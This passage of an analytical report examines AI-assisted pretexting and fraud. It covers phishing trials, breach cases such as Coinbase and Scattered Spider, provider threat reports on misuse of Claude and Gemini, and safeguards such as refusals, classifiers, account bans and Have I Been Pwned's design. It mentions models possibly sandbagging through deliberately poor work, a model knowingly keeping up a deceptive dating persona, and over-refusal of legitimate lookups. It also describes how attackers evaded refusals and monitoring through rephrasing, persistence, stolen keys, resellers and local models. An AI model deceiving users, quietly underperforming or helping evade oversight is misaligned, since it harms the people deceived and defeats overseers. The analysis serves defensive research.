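The trials also stopped at the first click, reply or rating, so they didn't test sustained conversations. Meta's test did include conversations, but the victims were language models. A conversation gives a pretexter time to build trust, explain away a mistake and collect more facts, as in the FTC's example of the fake survey, but it also gives the target time to become suspicious and ask questions. The success rate of sustained conversations could therefore be higher or lower than the click rate.

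Phone calls differ even more from what these trials measured. Heiding and Lermen list voice among the channels they did not explore, and Heiding and colleagues name it as future work. A caller has to answer at once and sound believable, while the person called has less time to check anything. A phone trial would have to count disclosures instead of clicks and compare the agent with a human caller who has the same facts.

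### Why a click is not a loss

In the trials that counted clicks, a click led to a harmless page. In a real attack, the victim would usually still have to enter a password or send money, and the thief would have to get past any further checks. One older participant who clicked told Heiding and Lermen about nearly losing money in a recent real scam, which failed because the bank declined the transaction.

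Click counts can also misrepresent how many people a message convinced. Some people may click out of curiosity and go no further. Security software opens links automatically, and Maroni had to leave out several such visits. A pretext meant to get a reply or a call back may succeed without a click.

Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a loss, so they used figures from online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale or another desired action, with a median of 2.35%. They assumed that each successful attack brings in $136. At the median rate, an attacker would earn about $1.72 per email if 54% of recipients clicked, and 33 cents at the 10.4% click rate that Czybik and colleagues measured.

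This difference greatly affects the claim by Heiding and colleagues that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns. They estimate that building the system takes $16,120 worth of labour. At the median, an attacker who values time at the global average wage would recover that after emailing 9,878 people. With a click rate of 10.4% in the same model, the attacker would have to email about 66,000. At the lowest marketing figure, each email would bring in slightly less than it cost, so the attacker would never break even.

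The model also overstates the human experts' time. It counts 30 minutes of work per email, although they wrote a single email for the whole group. Divided among 24 people, 30 minutes is 75 seconds each, close to the one minute counted for an AI email. The experts would need to write a new email for each kind of audience, but not for each person.

Multiplying the click rates by the marketing median implies that 0.24% of emails in the university trial and 1.3% in the smaller one would end in a loss. The cost thresholds for dossiers are based on a rate of 1%, and using 0.24% instead would make them about four times as high.

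Personalisation matters less to an attacker who needs only one click from anyone in an organisation. Suppose 20 employees each get an email and decide independently whether to click, at the rates for university staff with public information. The chance of at least one click would be 89% if the emails were personalised and 70% if they were generic. With 50 employees, the chances are over 99% and 95%. Good research should make the most difference when an attacker wants to get into a particular person's bank account, because emailing other people can't make up for a weak story.

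## Checking the tests against real attacks and leaked records

Real attacks are the best evidence on the later stages of pretexting, which the phishing trials did not reach. However, published accounts of these attacks often leave out how the attacker did the research. Two well-documented cases from 2025 provide a baseline because their methods work without AI.

### Coinbase's stolen customer records

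Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, gave overseas support staff access to customers' records. Fortune (2025) reported that criminals bribed some of those in India to pass on customer data. The State of Maine's *Data Breach Notifications* lists 69,461 people affected and dates the breach to 26 December 2024 and its discovery to 11 May 2025, four and a half months later. Coinbase received an email that day demanding money to keep the data private, according to the company's regulatory filing, which thrunt (2025) reproduces.

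Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* warned customers that the stolen data could include their name, phone number, address, birth date, images of identity documents, account balance and past transactions. The thieves did not get passwords or the private keys that control customers' funds. The criminals posed as Coinbase staff and, according to the notice, wanted the stolen details "to appear credible" when they tried to persuade customers to move their money.

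The thieves didn't need two of the four stages. They didn't have to link records, because a single record could hold the customer's name, phone number and balance, and they didn't have to pass an identity check, because the real customer made the transfer. The balances also showed them which customers were worth the effort. Herley thought the difficulty of finding this out would hold targeted attackers back.

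Coinbase first expected the incident to cost between $180 million and $400 million, as Bloomberg Tax reported in *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers' Disclosure of User Data* (2025). It paid $311.2 million in 2025 to reimburse customers and cover direct legal costs, according to its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). That is about $4,480 for each person in the stolen records. The average loss was probably lower, since the total includes legal costs, and many of these people presumably lost nothing. But even if only a tenth of the money went to victims, the thieves took about $450 per person, or 28 times the $16 it cost to research someone with Paleka and colleagues' agent. The thieves could have afforded such research, but they already had better data than it would have produced.

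These figures don't give a success rate, because Coinbase has not published how many customers the criminals contacted or how many sent money. Cryptocurrency customers are also unusually attractive victims, since nobody can reverse a transfer. But a person familiar with the incident told Fortune (2025) that the hackers had also targeted other companies that provide outsourced support, in some cases successfully. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

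### Scattered Spider's calls to help desks

Scattered Spider is a criminal group that deceives the IT help desks of large companies. *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025), an advisory by the FBI and other agencies in the US, Canada, Australia and Britain, describes how the group moved from broad phishing to researching individual employees. Its members draw on social media, other open sources, commercial intelligence tools and leaked databases. They then make several calls to learn how the company resets passwords and what a reset for a particular employee would require. Finally, they pose as that employee and persuade the help desk to reset the password or send login codes to a device they control.

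All four stages are present here, and the result is often data theft, extortion or ransomware. But the stages overlap, because callers also use the early calls to collect facts. Even a caller who fails a security question learns which fact they still need.

The FBI does not estimate how many calls succeed or how much the leaked data contributes. The case shows that leaks and open sources can supply enough information for a complete attack, but we can't tell from it how many help desks would have refused a caller who had only the open sources.

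### Models that process stolen records

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a user of a Russian-language hacking forum who showed other members how to analyse stealer logs with Claude. The model sorted the websites a victim had visited into categories such as social networks and games, ranked them by number of visits and built a profile of the victim's habits. An attacker with thousands of logs could use such profiles to decide quickly whom to pursue. A short script can count visits, so the model probably helped most by working out what unfamiliar sites were for. Anthropic expected the profiles to make later attacks more targeted, but reported no later attack, pretext or loss.

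In another case from August 2025, the attacker did use stolen records to tailor messages to victims. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. The agent analysed the stolen files, helped to set ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 and wrote ransom notes that quoted each victim's finances and number of employees. It also drew up plans for extorting individuals whose data was in the files. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid. Although this was extortion rather than pretexting, an agent that can use stolen files to write tailored threats could presumably use them to write tailored pretexts too.

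Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later cases, from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One French-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, ran a shop for stolen payment cards. ShinyHunters is known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. The platform behind the shop also made several French breach dumps searchable, including about 400,000 telecoms records with bank account numbers. The criminal kept developing the shop with Claude, using access stolen from an Anthropic customer. Others in the same network tricked employees by phone and email to get into their companies' systems, but Anthropic did not connect this to the searchable dumps.

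A lone French-speaking hacktivist built a larger search tool with Claude's help. It held tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers, data from breaches of the justice system, and records the hacktivist had stolen. The software converted identity numbers and phone numbers to a standard format to cross-reference the files. The hacktivist then put the tool on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people associated with a political movement. This case involved collecting and linking personal data. The exposure is harmful in itself, but Anthropic did not report that anyone had used the results in a pretext.

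In both French cases, the model helped write software that did the searching. An Iranian security unit used Claude in a similar way, to build tools that found the names behind phone numbers and messaging accounts. Unlike the linking tests, this work didn't depend on a model reading what people had written. AI only saved programming time, since a skilled programmer could have built the same tools more slowly without it. Once a tool exists, its users can look people up without sending anything to a model provider.

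An espionage group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 and links to Russia broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It combined guest records with data stolen from guests' devices to find targets connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. Claude helped the group compile lists of phishing targets, run its phishing systems and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic did not specify whether Claude also matched the hotel records to the devices.

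The group did cause losses, including the theft of mail from at least eight organisations in a separate phishing campaign. But Anthropic did not trace any attack in which the group based a story on a person's hotel record and used that story to steal the person's mail. The case therefore shows that AI was used in several parts of a successful operation, but not that the combined data made the deception more convincing.

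### Research on targets from open sources

Google has mostly caught government-backed groups using its Gemini models for research before an attack. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described activity from late 2025:

- APT42, an Iranian group, looked for official email addresses and researched its targets' possible business partners to find a credible pretext. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond.
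- UNC2970, a North Korean group that often poses as corporate recruiters, profiled important targets and looked up technical job roles and salaries at security and defence companies.
- UNC6418, which Google has not attributed to a country, searched for particular email addresses and account credentials. Soon afterwards it sent phishing to all of those accounts.

APT42's use of a biography is the clearest example of a model turning facts about one person into a pretext, and UNC6418 is the clearest example of research leading to an attack. Google did not report a victim in any of the three cases. It had not seen government-backed groups gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI, and at that time it had no evidence that attackers were using advertised autonomous agents in real operations.

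The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that attackers were using agents to look for weaknesses in companies' software. Their research on people still looked like ordinary chatbot use. Some asked models to map the finance, security and human resources departments of large companies. One tried to identify the exact computer an important target used, and asked for photographs of the person with it. These requests belong to the collecting stage, and Google did not describe the messages or losses that may have followed.

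The nearest real counterpart to Paleka and colleagues' agent is a tool built by an Iran-linked group that Anthropic calls GTG-30004. The tool automatically profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora from open sources. At $16 each, 500 profiles would cost $8,000, which is little for a government. The group already had a list of targets, so the tool didn't have to choose them. Anthropic gave no figures for the profiles' accuracy and did not report what the group did with them.

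### Conversations run by a model

In three of Anthropic's cases, the model took part in the deception itself over many messages. The published trials with human recipients did not test this.

An operation that Anthropic linked to an Iranian opposition group impersonated a real activist on Telegram. An agent running on Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to copy his style, then held political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators analysed about 52,000 messages from these conversations and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. This was successful pretexting, because the operators obtained information under a false identity. They did not need leaked data, because the activist's own posts were enough to imitate him.

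In the second case, an operator working in Chinese tried to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters. The operator used other software to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude matched identities across platforms and picked out people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble or separation from their families. It then wrote approaches in Syrian Arabic, which the operator could not speak, and translated the replies as they arrived. The case covers collecting, linking and convincing. Anthropic did not report whether anyone agreed to become an informant.

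The third case is the only one in the report's section on scams and fraud. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were AI personas, although it advertised the service as entirely human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, or up to 94 per person on average. Users lost money buying coins in the apps to pay for more messages, but Anthropic did not estimate how much.

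The studio did no research on its users beforehand. It could talk to everyone cheaply, and it relied on the conversation to build trust. This is the scalable kind of attack that Herley expected to dominate. But the studio hired real people to make live video calls and follow users back on social media. Some users were evidently checking whether their match was real, and the studio could not satisfy them with text alone.

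### Looking for a complete chain

The table lists the stages in which a model helped. "Software" means the model helped write a program for the stage, and "no" means only that Anthropic or Google did not report any help.

| Case | Collect | Link | Convince | Identity check | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealer-log profiles | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| Searchable French dumps | Software | Unclear | No | No | None |
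| Hacktivist's name search (GTG-50029) | Software | Software | No | No | People's records exposed |
| Hotel guests (GTG-20006) | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Mail stolen, but not traced to the hotel data |
| APT42 | Yes | No | Yes | No | None |
| UNC2970 | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| UNC6418 | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Phishing sent |
| Profiles of hundreds (GTG-30004) | Yes | Unclear | No | No | None |
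| Impersonated activist (GTG-84006) | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Contacts deceived and profiled |
| Recruitment in Syria (GTG-14010) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Approaches planned and coached |
| Dating apps (GTG-15001) | No | No | Yes | No | Users paid |

No case in these reports shows a model helping with all four stages. The recruitment operation comes closest, with three, but it had no known result and did not have to pass an identity check. The reports also don't trace any leaked record through a pretext to a financial loss.

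Anthropic did describe one criminal who defeated identity checks, though it did not specify Claude's part in the attack. Victims went through what looked like a service's normal verification process on a copy of its website. The copy passed everything on to the real service, and the criminal took over the session once the victim was verified. This method doesn't require a dossier, because the victim supplies the answers.

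### What a provider can and cannot see

A model provider sees what people ask its models to do, but it often can't see what they do next. Anthropic acknowledges that its view of an influence operation ends once the operation goes live. The same must be true when a fraudster uses Claude to research someone and then makes a phone call. The provider also sees only the work done with its own models. The dating studio used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make pictures.

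Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they are not typical misuse. The report has nine influence operations, six weapons cases and one scam, although fraud is far more common than missile design. These proportions therefore can't be used to estimate how common pretexting with AI is. Providers also decide what to publish about their own products, and outsiders can rarely check what they report.

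The reports also don't measure uplift the way a trial could. Anthropic judges uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth. For example, it describes a Chinese surveillance unit in which a single office now does work that once took several teams of analysts, and produces thousands of investigations a month. That suggests a large saving in labour, but it doesn't show how many of the investigations were accurate or how many the teams used to complete.

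The cases may also understate what current models can do. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved the company's most capable class of models. Safeguards may have kept attackers away, or attackers may have had little need for the best model to sort a file or hold a conversation.

### Are complete chains rare or hard to see?

Fraudsters probably seldom need all four stages. The Coinbase thieves skipped two, and the dating studio skipped three. An attacker who buys a good record doesn't have to research the victim, and one who can persuade the victim to send money doesn't have to impersonate them to a bank. All four stages are useful mainly to someone who starts with an incomplete record and has to get past a help desk, as Scattered Spider does.

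Anthropic's logs offer some support for this explanation. The company could describe the activist's impersonators, the recruiter and the dating studio because they ran their conversations through Claude. If many fraudsters were using Claude both to research people from leaks and to talk to them, Anthropic would probably have caught some and would have had good reason to publish such a striking case.

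But a complete chain could also leave very few traces. The French hacktivist used stolen access keys for a month, so the activity was mixed in with that of the keys' owners. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers using intermediaries and automatically created accounts to get anonymous access to models. A contractor used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic could ban the account without affecting it. A provider might never notice a fraudster who ran a local model and made the calls by phone.

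Organisations on the victim's side have the opposite problem, because they may have evidence of the fraud but usually cannot tell whether a person or an agent prepared the caller's notes. Coinbase knows that customers sent money to impostors, and a bank may have a recording of a suspicious call. Documenting the full chain means connecting the provider's logs with the victim's loss, but the two organisations that hold the evidence may not know they are looking at the same crime.

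The lack of published cases is some evidence against thousands of groups running complete chains openly on Claude or Gemini, but it is compatible with dozens doing so, and with many more elsewhere. Suppose a provider has a 1% chance of noticing any given group that runs a complete chain on its service and publishing the case. The chance of no published case would then be 74% with 30 such groups, about 5% with 300, and almost zero with 1,000. The 1% is a guess, and it would be much too high for groups that use local models.

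Both explanations are probably right, but for different kinds of attack. Attacks that use all four stages are probably uncommon because easier frauds exist. Shorter combinations, such as a model that sorts stolen records for a human caller, are likely more common than reported because each part looks ordinary to whoever sees it.

Police could help settle the question by examining suspects' devices, which may hold the leaked file, the model's output and the record of calls together. Companies could also plant fictional customers in their databases and give each one a small online presence that includes a detail missing from the customer record. A caller who used only the stolen record would suggest a method like the one in the Coinbase case, while a caller who also knew the online detail must have linked the record to the web. The company would then know how often criminals make that link,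 but it would still have to find out whether they used an agent to do it.

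## Safeguards in the model and on the provider's platform

Every request to a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, goes through that provider. The provider therefore has several chances to interrupt a pretexter's research.

### What a provider can do

Developers train a model on examples of requests it should decline, and it learns to decline similar ones. The model can't check whether a stated purpose is true, because its only evidence is the user's messages and its tools' results.

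Providers can also run classifiers, which are separate programs that score what users send and what the model produces. A classifier can block an answer that the model would otherwise give. The provider chooses the score that triggers action. A stricter setting stops more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work.

To monitor use over a longer period, the provider looks for patterns across a session, an account or a group of accounts that seem to belong to the same person. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators review suspicious activity they learn about from detection software, enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. The company then bans the accounts, uses its findings to improve its safeguards and sometimes shares those findings with governments and others.

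Verifying customers makes bans more effective, because opening a new account is much easier than getting a new identity document. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* (2026) reported that from 8 July Anthropic could ask consumers to confirm their age or identity in certain circumstances. The change did not apply to business accounts or to the developer platform, where someone building a profiling agent would most likely work.

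### What the policies prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has two rules that directly address profiling. One prohibits unmasking anonymous people, compiling dossiers or aggregating personal information "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". The other prohibits building a profile of someone from several sources to sell or pass on without the person's awareness and agreement, if this furthers another prohibited use. Under both rules, whether a dossier is a violation depends on its purpose.

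Some of the other rules apply whatever the purpose. Users may not collect private information, including health data and non-public contact details, without permission. This probably rules out looking up a stranger in a breach dump. Users also may not track people's movements, online activities or associations without consent, or build tools to do so. Separate bans on phishing, social engineering and impersonation cover the pretext itself.

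The surveillance rules make exceptions for journalism, authorised security research and analysis that people have agreed to, which presumably includes checking one's own exposure. They don't mention looking up a prospective date or business partner. A single check of public information seems to be allowed, but repeated checks over months might count as tracking the person. Anthropic can also agree to different restrictions with some government customers.

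The current version of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most changes as clarifications, with new examples based partly on surveillance cases the company had found. The old rules already prohibited the surveillance in those cases, so the main problem was enforcement.

A provider's policy is poor evidence of how its model will behave. Kim and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Google both had policies against compromising people's privacy. Yet when they asked for lists of professors and their contact details, Google's Gemini refused and OpenAI's GPT-4o complied.

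### One request or the whole dossier

Suppose Laura and Victor each ask an agent where Daniel Marsh works and whether the photographs on his profile are really of him. Laura has a date with him, while Victor plans to phone him and pose as his bank. Their requests are identical, so a provider that judges each request separately has to answer both or refuse both. If it refuses, it also turns away journalists checking sources and companies checking suppliers.

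Later, Laura learns that Marsh is who he claims to be, asks whether he has a conviction for violence, and stops. Victor, however, goes on to ask for Marsh's birth date, former addresses, mother's maiden name, phone company and bank. Together, these requests look like preparation for passing an identity check, although none is damning by itself and someone researching a family tree might make the first three.

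Evidence from separate requests can be combined. Let $r_i$ be how many times more common request *i* is among fraudsters than among other users. If the requests are independent, then

$$\text{odds of fraud after } n \text{ requests} = \text{odds before} \times r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n$$

If one in 1,000 people who look someone up intends fraud, the odds of fraud start at 1 to 999. A single request that is four times as common among fraudsters as among other people raises the probability of fraud to only 0.4%. Five such requests, if independent, multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability to about 51%. The true figure would be lower because real requests are related. A family historian who wants a birth date, for example, probably wants the maiden name too. But the requests taken together are still much better evidence than any one of them.

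An account's history can provide further evidence of misuse. If Victor asks the same five questions about forty strangers, there are few innocent explanations. Checking the history works best against large-scale fraud. A stalker may research only one person, as Docusearch's client did, and his requests could look like those of someone tracing a lost relative.

People who audit their own exposure create the opposite problem. Their requests look just like Victor's because they want to know whether a stranger could find their former addresses and security answers. A provider could solve this by verifying that the user is the person in the dossier.

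The provider also has options between a full answer and a ban. Anthropic's policy allows it to warn users or to throttle or limit their access before it suspends or terminates an account. An agent could also confirm what a user already claims to know without supplying anything new. Laura could then confirm that Marsh works where he told her he does, but Victor would not get a list of former addresses. This would protect people less well against someone with a breach dump, who could use the agent to check which stolen records are correct.

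Judging the accumulated dossier reduces privacy, because the provider has to keep a record of what its users looked up. That record would contain the same combination of facts that makes a dossier dangerous, as well as the research of every journalist who uses the service. Some business customers have agreements that the provider will keep no data, and Anthropic found that the operators of one platform had hidden what their users were asking by using a service that kept no data.

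### How often models refuse

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often models refuse to look up a named private person, or how often they refuse people with a legitimate reason. The closest results measure something else or mix several things together.

In 2024, Kim and colleagues found that safeguards activated only in certain scenarios and on certain services. Giving a model web tools often made it more permissive, which is worrying because an agent needs those tools to research a target. All the models in that study are long out of date.

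When Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 redacted interviews with scientists, it gave no name for 22 of them. They counted refusals together with cases where the agent tried but failed to find a name, so the refusal rate could be anywhere from zero to 67%.

Malloy and Tegawende asked 40 coding agents to copy a website in a way that would suit spear phishing, and presented the task as legitimate. None refused outright, but some may have only appeared to comply. The researchers raise the possibility that more advanced models recognised the danger and deliberately did poor work. Claude Opus 4 used about 370,000 tokens (fragments of words) and produced all the expected pages, whereas the newer Opus 4.5 used about 520 tokens and produced none. The Opus 4.5 result could be a quiet refusal or a technical fault, so a test that counts only explicit refusals may miss some of what a safeguard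 does.

By contrast, Anthropic's system card reports that its models refused between 86% and 94% of harmful computer tasks, including surveillance. Those tasks were designed to be harmful, whereas a request to look someone up usually gives no sign of harm. The high refusal rate therefore doesn't show that the models would, or should, refuse Victor's first question.

False refusals matter because most people who look someone up mean no harm. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million lookups are for fraud, and a filter refuses 90% of the fraudulent lookups and 5% of the rest. It stops 900 fraudulent lookups and 49,950 legitimate ones, so 98% of its refusals are mistakes. For even half of its refusals to be right, it could wrongly refuse only about one legitimate lookup in 1,100. Any filter that judges single requests will have this problem if fraud is rare.

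A useful test would give models pairs of tasks like Laura's and Victor's. Testers would record whether the model refused and how much of each task it completed, and they would let the sessions run long enough for the two to diverge. They would also include requests from journalists and from people auditing their own exposure. A developer could then report how often the model helped with harmful requests together with how often it refused legitimate ones, since a model can bring either rate to zero by refusing everything or nothing.

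### What happened in the reported cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report shows how its safeguards performed against people who really were misusing Claude:

| Case | What Claude refused | What it did anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian security units (GTG-34007) | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Many requests to build surveillance software |
| Iranian malware developer (GTG-30006) | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Work whose purpose was less obvious |
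| Chinese security organs (GTG-14021) | A weekly report on suppressing unrest, at first | Guidance naming ten citizens to "control", and daily briefings on dissidents |
| Recruitment in Syria (GTG-14010) | Covert interrogation and large-scale creation of fake personas | Profiles of vulnerable people and messages to them |
| Dating apps (GTG-15001) | Almost nothing | Conversations in which AI personas passed as people |

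Refusals seem to have depended on how openly a request revealed its purpose. In the Iranian case, Claude refused to profile dissidents but helped build tools that could produce such profiles in bulk. A request to profile a dissident is plainly harmful, but a company tidying its customer list could also ask for software that matches phone numbers to names.

The dating apps are an extreme example. Their instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation showed that the studio was charging people who thought they were talking to a human. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character, so better detection alone would not have fixed those cases.

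Persistent users can get past refusals. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the case of the Chinese security organs, where one user got past a refusal and another had many sessions without any intervention.

None of this gives a general refusal rate. Anthropic's investigators wrote about people who had got something useful from Claude, so their report omits anyone who gave up after a refusal. This makes refusals look less effective than they are. The report also omits operations that Anthropic never noticed, which makes Anthropic's monitoring look better than it is.

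### Whether monitoring can catch deanonymization

Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can stop people from using models to identify the owners of pseudonymous accounts. They suggest that monitoring and better refusals might help but are "pessimistic" about detection because each step of their method looks harmless. Paleka and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, focus instead on the law and warn of the power AI gives governments and others if there are no legal limits.

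In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leaning. Marketing firms sort posts in much the same way, so a single batch would not have looked unusual. Anthropic still found the platform while it was a pilot, and saw no evidence that the operator had gone on to infiltrate or hack real targets.

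A Russian procurement manager's requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers also looked ordinary individually, but together they showed an attempt to get around European trade controls. Anthropic detected this too, although it called such activity particularly hard to identify.

So detection is possible even when the steps look harmless. But both operators left a lot of evidence, including repeated templates and documents that described their aims, while someone who wants to identify the owner of one forum account might send only a few dozen requests. Lermen and colleagues were also writing about blocking an attempt as it happens, whereas Anthropic often caught people after they had got much of what they wanted. Monitoring probably works fairly well against a business that profiles thousands of people but poorly against someone with a single target.

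Monitoring also depends on knowing who made each request. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller and carried requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Reviewing all the activity on that account together would mix the customers' research, and one fraudster's dossier could go unnoticed among other people's ordinary work. Stolen access keys cause the same problem.

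### What a ban costs an attacker

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total includes every kind of violation, and many of the accounts may have belonged to the same people. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, and the operator of a platform that gave biologists access to Claude from unsupported regions regained access within days of a ban.

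How much a ban deters a fraudster depends on how much work the account does before the provider closes it. Suppose that a replacement account costs $50 and that each dossier costs $16 in other expenses. If the provider closes an account after ten dossiers, replacing it adds $5 to the cost of each. At a 1% success rate, the payout needed to break even rises from $1,600 to $2,100. If the provider closes the account after 500 dossiers, that payout rises by only $10. Faster detection would therefore deter fraudsters more than a larger number of late bans, but providers don't publish how long banned accounts had been in use.

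Bans can be more effective when providers share information. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after a ban, and this led Anthropic to a political influence operation in Kenya. The dating apps used models from several companies, so Anthropic shared its findings with the others. Without such cooperation, people can do whatever the most permissive provider allows. The biologists' platform, for example, sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

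### Models that attackers run themselves

None of these measures works on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse, but a user can modify it afterwards, and the developer has no user accounts to monitor or close. Czybik and colleagues used small open-weight models to write the emails in their university trial. If criminals had done the same, no model provider would have seen their requests.

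Provider safeguards therefore do little to prevent tailored messages, since those small models got 10.4% of recipients to click. They do even less when an attacker can find a birth date by running a text search on a breach dump. They can do more to hinder long investigations and account linking, where stronger models have an advantage. Lermen and colleagues' agents relied on standard commercial services, which a provider could monitor or withdraw.

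Evidence from biology suggests that strict safeguards can keep people from using the best models. Anthropic described a researcher outside the US who was planning experiments on bird flu. Its biology classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used only the weakest ones, which Anthropic judged to have given limited, mostly clerical help. Biology is an easier case, though, because far fewer people need to adapt a dangerous virus than need to look someone up. An equally strict filter on research about people would block a great deal of legitimate work.

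Anthropic offers verified users in biology and cybersecurity access with adjusted safeguards. Its policy lists a programme for each field but none for people who investigate others for a living. A similar programme could let journalists and licensed investigators run long searches while everyone else faced stricter limits. Membership would have to depend on more than a job title, because Docusearch also found people as a business.

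The advantage of hosted models may be temporary. Once an open-weight model can do the work of today's best agents, attackers can keep using it however much hosted safeguards improve. Until then, providers can make the most capable research more expensive and riskier for attackers. An agent running on an attacker's own computer still has to get its facts from somewhere, so the search tools and lookup services it uses can impose limits that its model does not.

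## Safeguards in search tools and lookup services

Chen and colleagues found that what an agent can learn about a stranger depends heavily on its search tools. Without web search, no more than 7% of the facts that any of five models gave about conference authors were correct. With search, 71% of GPT-4o's facts were correct, but only 3% of DeepSeek V3's were. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced less than one correct fact per person with ordinary search, compared with about 89 in the researchers' own agent, which could also open pages and follow links. That agent also planned and checked its work better, so tools don't explain the whole difference. Instructing the models to refuse such work blocked almost nothing, which is another reason to set limits elsewhere.

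### What Have I Been Pwned returns

A lookup service can be useful without disclosing anyone's records. The Australian security researcher Troy Hunt launched Have I Been Pwned in 2013 so people could find out whether their data appeared in breach dumps and, later, stealer logs. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the public search accepts one email address or username at a time, and the service never stores a password next to an address.

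According to Have I Been Pwned's *API Documentation*, searching for an email address normally returns only the names of the breaches that contain it. A user can also ask for a description of each breach, including the kinds of data it exposed. Someone who checks their own address might learn that a shop leaked their birth date, and so be wary of callers who know it. An impostor who searches for the same address doesn't get the birth date, but does learn which companies the person has used, and so which one to claim to be calling from. People can prevent this by opting out of the public search.

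Just revealing that an address appears in certain breaches could do harm. The service classes 87 of its 1,006 breaches as sensitive and shows them only to someone who can receive email at the address. Hunt introduced this rule after the breach of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. In *The ethics of running a data breach search service*, he rejected the argument that the people in that breach had already lost their privacy. He didn't extend the rule to every breach, partly because that would make it much harder for a bank to check whether its customers were at risk. The rule also protects people who never joined the breached site. In *Who decides who doesn't deserve privacy*, Hunt points out that some of the addresses in a breached AI-companion service would have been entered by people other than their owners.

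An organisation can search every address on its web domain once it proves that it controls the domain, for example by adding a code to the domain's settings. This requirement keeps strangers out, but the results include sensitive breaches, so an employer could discover that an employee used a work address on a dating site.

The rules for stealer logs are stricter because the logs reveal where people have accounts. Only someone verified as controlling a domain can search the logs through the programming interface, and the results never include passwords.

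### Checking a password without revealing it

A separate part of the service lets a website check whether a new password has leaked, without sending the password. It uses a hash, a string of characters that a program calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can simply run the calculation backwards. Hunt, in *Understanding Have I Been Pwned's Use of SHA-1 and k-Anonymity*, gives an example with the password "P@ssw0rd":

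1. The website calculates the password's 40-character hash, which begins with 21BD1.
2. It sends only those five characters to the service.
3. The service returns the other 35 characters of every leaked password's hash that begins the same way, along with how often each password has appeared. In Hunt's example, there were 788.
4. The website looks for the rest of its own hash in the list. It finds a match with a count of 83,129, so it can tell the user to choose another password.

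The service can't tell which of the 788 passwords the website was checking, or whether it was any of them. Sending four characters would make each response 16 times longer, while sending six would hide the password among only about 50. By 2026 the service was handling about 18 billion of these requests a month (Hunt, *HIBP Mega Update*), so this kind of privacy is practical on a very large scale.

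Paying subscribers can check email addresses in a similar way by sending six characters of the hash. In Hunt's example, the service returned entries for 393 addresses. If the address has leaked, the service could narrow it down to those 393, so Hunt slightly overstates the protection when he calls the six characters useless for identifying the address. The subscriber also receives breach names for the other 392. Have I Been Pwned's *Terms of Use* require subscribers to discard those entries immediately, but the service can't check whether they do.

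This method protects the person searching but not the person they search for. A pretexter who already knows a victim's address can still get the same list of breaches.

### What happened when the service limited searches

Have I Been Pwned's programming interface, which lets other software run searches, at first required no account or fee and had no limits. In 2016, after signs of misuse, Hunt announced in *The Have I Been Pwned API, rate limiting and commercial use* that the interface would accept only one request per second from each internet address.

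Abusers got around the limit by spreading their requests across many IP addresses. *Authentication and the Have I Been Pwned API* (Hunt, 2019) describes a day with 1.06 million requests, peaking at 14,000 a minute. In one hour, 82 IP addresses on a single Thai network sent 15,573 requests, or about one every 19 seconds from each. When Hunt asked a hosting company about similar traffic, the company found that it came from hacked servers.

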